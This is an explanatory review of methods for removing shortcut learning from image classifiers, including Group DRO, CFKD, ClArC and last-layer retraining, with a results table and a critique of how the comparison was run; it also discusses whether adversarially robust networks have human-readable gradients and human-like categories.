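Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that the formula alone fails for large networks. These networks can memorise all their training pictures, so every group's training loss falls close to zero even if the network fails on new pictures from a small group. When they also penalised large weights more strongly or stopped training early, worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task.

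*Deep feature reweighting* retrains only a network's last layer, which sets how much each feature counts, on a small set with equal numbers of pictures from each group. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduced the method after finding that ordinary networks learn features of both the object and the background. The method can't work if the useful features never reach the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, report that networks sometimes discard these features in earlier layers, and that using features from all layers improves worst-group accuracy.

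### A comparison on nine small datasets

Delzer and Bender compared these five repairs under difficult conditions, with few pictures and very strong shortcuts. They built eight datasets of 1,000 pictures each, two for each of four tasks:

- Squares: is a small square dark or bright? The shortcut is the brightness of the background.
- Smiling: is a person smiling? The shortcut is how bold a watermark is.
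- Blond: is a person blond? The shortcut is whether the person is a man or a woman.
- Camelyon17: does a tissue sample contain breast cancer? The shortcut is a colour cast that depends on the hospital.

In the symmetric version of each task, the shortcut gave the right answer for 98% of the pictures with each label. This left two minority groups of ten pictures each, eight for training and two for validation, which researchers use to choose a method's settings. In the asymmetric version, only one group was that small. A ninth dataset had 1,507 pictures of ovarian follicles, whose size was a naturally occurring shortcut for their stage of development.

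All the repair methods started from the same ResNet-18 networks. The table shows average group accuracy, which is the mean of the accuracies on the four groups. For these results, every method that needed group labels had the correct ones.

| Dataset | No repair (%) | CFKD (%) | RR-ClArC (%) | P-ClArC (%) | Group DRO (%) | Feature reweighting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
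| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
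| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

CFKD scored highest in six of the nine cases. It raised accuracy by about 19 points on average, compared with 14 for RR-ClArC, 11 for P-ClArC, 7 for Group DRO and 4 for deep feature reweighting.

An average can hide a group on which the network still does badly. On the symmetric smiling task, the unrepaired network's average accuracy was 51.3%, about what it would score by relying only on the watermark, which gives the right answer for nearly everyone in two groups and almost no one in the other two. In its worst group, the network classified only about 350 of 4,850 test faces correctly, or 7.3%. CFKD raised worst-group accuracy to 51.2%, the largest improvement of any method on the task, but guessing between the two possible answers would score 50%. Group DRO raised average accuracy by five points but lowered worst-group accuracy from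 7.3% to 4.8%.

CFKD failed on the asymmetric version of Camelyon17. Average group accuracy stayed at 75.4% and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%, whereas Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 75.6%. Delzer and Bender checked the altered tissue images for a cause. As intended, some showed changes to the cells and others mainly to the colour, but the researchers lacked the medical knowledge to judge whether the images were realistic or correctly labelled. They found no explanation for the failure and no clear way to fix it.

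### Problems with the comparison

The teacher in these experiments was a network trained on data without the shortcut. CFKD therefore indirectly used information that a hospital with only biased data would lack, unless an expert replaced the network as the teacher. With four altered versions of each of 1,000 pictures, that expert would have to make about 4,000 judgements.

The conditions also put deep feature reweighting at a disadvantage. Its inventors recommend retraining the last layer on pictures that the network hasn't seen, but Delzer and Bender reused training pictures so that every method had the same data. In most cases this left 32 pictures, and the network already classified all of them correctly, so it could learn almost nothing from them.

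Bender also helped devise CFKD, and both researchers co-wrote the 2025 paper about it. The comparison repeats all five CFKD scores from that paper's main table unchanged, so it is not an independent check of them. But the score for deep feature reweighting on symmetric Camelyon17 was 71.9% in the earlier paper and 63.2% in the comparison.

Every method except CFKD requires labels showing which pictures contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried to get these labels with SpRAy, which sorts heatmaps into groups. It gave usable labels for only five of the nine datasets, and even then a person usually had to pick out the groups by eye. On the symmetric smiling task, SpRAy's labels put 30 pictures in the group of unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, but only six of them belonged there. With SpRAy's labels instead of the correct ones, RR-ClArC's average group accuracy on this task fell from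 68.7% to 57.0%. On the follicles it fell to 68.8%, below that of the unrepaired network.

Choosing each method's settings was also unreliable. With two validation pictures in a minority group, the accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single picture changes the average over four groups by 12.5 points. On the asymmetric blond task, P-ClArC scored higher on the validation pictures when applied after the first layer, but applying it in a later layer worked better on the test pictures. CFKD partly avoids this problem by instead measuring the share of altered pictures in which the teacher agrees that the label has really changed.

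### Unknown shifts and attacks

These experiments tested whether a repair removed a shortcut that the researchers already knew about. They provide much weaker evidence about how repaired networks handle unfamiliar pictures in general. For example, the Camelyon17 test pictures came from the same two hospitals as the training pictures, so the experiment did not test the repaired networks on pictures from a third hospital. Caution about a broader benefit is reasonable because, in the DomainBed tests, no specialised method for unfamiliar kinds of pictures beat ordinary training by more than a point on average.

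There is some evidence that explanations can help with shortcuts nobody has identified. Ross and colleagues trained one network on the digits with grey squares, recorded which pixels it relied on most, and penalised a second network for relying on the same ones. The second network reached normal test accuracy, although no one had marked the squares. Engineers can repeat this to produce several networks that use different cues, but an expert still has to choose among them. Later networks in the series sometimes went back to using the squares.

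SpRAy also found patterns that Delzer and Bender were not looking for. It grouped some Camelyon17 images by a black bar. The bar appeared only in samples of healthy tissue, so it may be a real shortcut. The researchers had no labels for the bar and did not test whether removing its influence would help.

Bender and colleagues found that CFKD improved networks even when the training data had no built-in shortcut. They think the teacher passed on knowledge about other, unknown shortcuts. The teacher could also have helped because it had learned from more data than the network it was teaching.

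The evidence that explanations help against attacks is even weaker. Ross and colleagues mentioned adversarial examples only as a possible use of their method, and Delzer and Bender did not attack the networks they repaired. If a penalty covers only a watermark, an attacker can still change every other pixel. In 2018 Ross and Doshi-Velez tried a broader penalty on the gradient, which doesn't require anyone to mark pixels. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports that this penalty made the networks' gradients more readable, and that digits altered to fool the networks looked like the digit the attacker wanted. The penalty doesn't depend on anyone understanding an explanation, so it is closer to adversarial training than to repairing a shortcut.

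### Gradients that people can read

Adversarial training also makes gradients more readable. Tsipras and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on digits, CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet. The gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that people notice. When the researchers made large changes to a picture to fool an adversarially trained network, the result often looked like an object from the category the network now predicted. With an ordinary network, the result looked like a noisy copy of the original.

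They suggest a reason with a simple mathematical example. The label $y$ is either +1 or −1. One strong cue equals $y$ 95% of the time, and $d$ weak cues are random numbers with an average of $\eta y$ and a standard deviation of 1. If $d$ is 10,000 and $\eta$ is 0.03, each weak cue is almost useless, but the sign of their average gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak cue by 0.06 in the wrong direction reduces this to 0.1%. The strong cue is still right 95% of the time, because a shift of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1.

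Ordinary training makes a program rely on the weak cues, because together they give higher accuracy, while adversarial training makes it rely on the strong one. If the program only adds up weighted inputs, the gradient of its score is the list of weights. The ordinary program's gradient would therefore be spread over 10,000 weak cues, and the robust program's would be concentrated on the strong cue. If the strong cues in photographs are mostly things people can see, robust networks should have more readable gradients.

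The example also shows why making a network more robust can lower its accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any program with 99% accuracy on this task is right at most 19% of the time under attack.

*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) describes adversarial training as giving networks a "human prior" over the features they can learn. The evidence is less firm than this suggests. Tsipras and colleagues called their own experiments "only exploratory", and *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that claims that networks are human-like rest mostly on pictures of what the networks compute. In *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*, Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2021) found that changes that fool ordinary networks can also contain meaningful patterns.

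More robust networks do not always have more readable gradients. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) measured how closely a network's gradients matched the direction that would make an image more typical of its dataset. On CIFAR-10, the match improved as robustness rose to a moderate level, then got worse as robustness increased further.

### Do robust networks use human categories?

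Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this directly with pictures on which two robust networks disagreed. They used four adversarially trained ImageNet networks. For each pair, a search program adjusted the inputs of an image generator to minimise

$$-\log f(A\mid x)-\log g(B\mid x).$$

Here $f(A\mid x)$ is the probability that one network gives to category $A$ for picture $x$, and $g(B\mid x)$ is the probability that the other gives to category $B$. The sum is close to zero only if one network is almost certain that the picture shows, say, a lion and the other almost certain that it shows a garbage truck. The categories were four animals and four vehicles, which make 56 ordered pairs. With six pairs of networks and three pictures for each combination, there were 1,008 pictures.

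Sixty people each saw 168 of the pictures, chose between the two categories and rated their confidence. Ten people judged each picture. On the pictures designed to make it disagree with another network, each network agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, about the same as guessing. A person's answer matched the majority choice of the other nine people 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks did no better on pictures where all ten people agreed.

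These four scores are weaker evidence against the networks than they look. People had to choose between two networks' answers, so each choice agreed with exactly one network, and the four scores had to average about 50% however human-like the networks were. A single network could still have scored much higher, as one whose categories matched people's did in a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, with at least 85.5%. The result shows that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others.

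A better test used 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these networks did not agree with people significantly more often. The gap might be smaller on ordinary photographs, because the search had selected pictures on which robust networks disagree, and nobody can run the same search on two particular people.

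The study included no ordinary networks, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training brings a network's categories closer to people's. Reznik and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment with digits and CIFAR-10 pictures in which people tended to agree with robust networks rather than ordinary ones, so adversarial training may help somewhat. But it only teaches a network to give the same answer after tiny changes to real photographs. It doesn't directly teach the network where to put the boundary between "lion" and "garbage truck" among pictures that differ more from those photographs.
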